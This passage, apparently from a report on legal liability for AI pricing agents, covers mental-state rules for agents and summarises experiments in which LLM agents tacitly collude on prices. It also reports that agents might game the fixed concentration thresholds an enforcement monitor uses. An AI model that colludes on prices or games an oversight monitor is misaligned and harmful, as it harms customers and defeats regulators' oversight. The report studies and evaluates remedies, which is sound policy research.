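If the imaginary human remembers everything the agent has ever processed, she has perfect recall of thousands of e-mails, which no real person has. If she remembers only what was in the model's context when it placed the order, the company could protect itself by having software summarize the e-mails first and leave out the awkward ones. A typical employee's memory is no better a standard, because it has nothing to do with how the agent works. Comparing the agent to a human therefore doesn't help here until somebody writes a rule about what counts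 as the agent's knowledge.

O'Keefe expects comparisons with humans to become more strained as agents become less like people. An agent may copy itself, erase its memory or predict almost perfectly what another copy will do. Suppose copies of one agent run both espresso shops, and each charges $385 because it correctly predicts that the other will. This looks like a cartel if the copies are compared to one person setting prices for both shops, but it is lawful if they are compared to two people who think alike.

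Giving agents duties of their own leaves the mental element in place but lets lawmakers define it to suit machines. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could count as knowing any information that somebody gave it while it was working. They also suggest creating offences without a mental element and marking them with an asterisk. An agent would commit "deceptive business practice*" if it made a false statement in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. A similar offence of insider trading* could forbid an agent to buy shares once confidential news about them had entered its input, however it interpreted the news. A developer could not escape this offence by leaving securities law out of the training text, so the offence would also address compliance by ignorance.

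A developer who only wants a safe agent can often ignore the question of whether it can have a guilty mind. An agent that never makes false statements to obtain money cannot commit fraud, whether or not it is capable of dishonesty. Similarly, an agent that never discusses prices with competitors cannot agree with them to fix prices. Insider trading is harder to prevent this way because buying shares is usually legal, so the developer has to control what the agent reads.

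For humans, the workshop's participants split evenly between trying to discover a person's real mental state and attributing whatever state best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most favoured some version of the second approach, though many remained sceptical of attributing mental states to them at all. Some thought that making agents legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that build them. Others objected that a fair hearing requires rights, such as a right to counsel or to appeal, so giving agents duties without any rights would be unworkable.

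Hernandez Delgado considers this legal status the most feasible part of the plan. Under Spanish law, certain bodies without legal personality, such as investment funds, can already hold separate assets and be sued and fined in their own name. An AI agent could have a similar pool of money to pay damages. This would help customers only if the law required somebody to put enough money in it.

### What has reduced collusion in simulated markets

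The simplest way to make an agent follow the law is to instruct it to. Keppo and colleagues found that telling two patient agents not to collude lowered their prices from 22 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. For the espresso machine, the lower price would be about $209, barely more than the shop pays for it. They caution that companies may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that outsiders may be unable to verify it.

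Other experiments found weaker effects. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same market and profit wording as the experiment by Fish and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V3.1 setting the prices. Without any remedy, the average price was about $346. A warning in the instructions that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to $316, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price of $295.

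Garra then kept the instructions the same and changed the profits. In each round, software deducted a penalty equal to the estimated chance of detection multiplied by the overcharges the shop had accumulated. The chance of detection rose with the market price. Nobody told the agents about the penalty; they only saw lower profits when prices stayed high. The average price fell to $302, close to the competitive price, and a search of the agents' plans found no clear sign that they had realised a regulator existed.

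A third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect, bringing the two agents down to $265. That is below even the lower competitive price for a market with such a seller, and Garra recognises that this may be too much pressure. These results come from one model with only seven runs per condition. The penalty was also immediate and proportional to the overcharge, whereas real antitrust damages come years later, if at all. Replacing the profit wording with the undercutting wording lowered the price to $280 with no regulator, a bigger drop than either the warning or the penalty achieved.

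*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of written rules with enforcement. Two agents each decided how much of two products to produce. They could not write to each other, but they could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the rival. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the agents had divided the market compared with competitive sellers.

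They ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rule. In the second, the agents' instructions banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the public sales data, issued warnings, imposed fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could suspend a persistent offender from the market.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
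|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion (score 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fast agents | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Mini agents | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written ban made no reliable difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Outside enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' explanation is that enforcement deters collusion when the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $1,000 a round and the enforcer acts one time in five, the penalty has to be at least $5,000.

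The enforcement result is impressive but has two weaknesses. The enforcing program measured market concentration and specialisation to detect collusion, and the researchers calculated their collusion scores from the same two measures. Agents that learned to keep those numbers down would look competitive even if they had found another way to collude, and the researchers accept that agents might game fixed thresholds. The agents under enforcement also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the reminders. The enforcer issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so this was not deterrence by a threat that rarely has to be carried out.

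Written instructions therefore range from highly effective to counterproductive, depending on the model, the market and the wording. This matters for any law that excuses a company for taking reasonable steps. The easiest step for the espresso company is to add "do not collude" to the agent's instructions. If a court accepted that as a defence, the company could escape liability even though it had never tested the instruction, which might have made the agent's behaviour worse.
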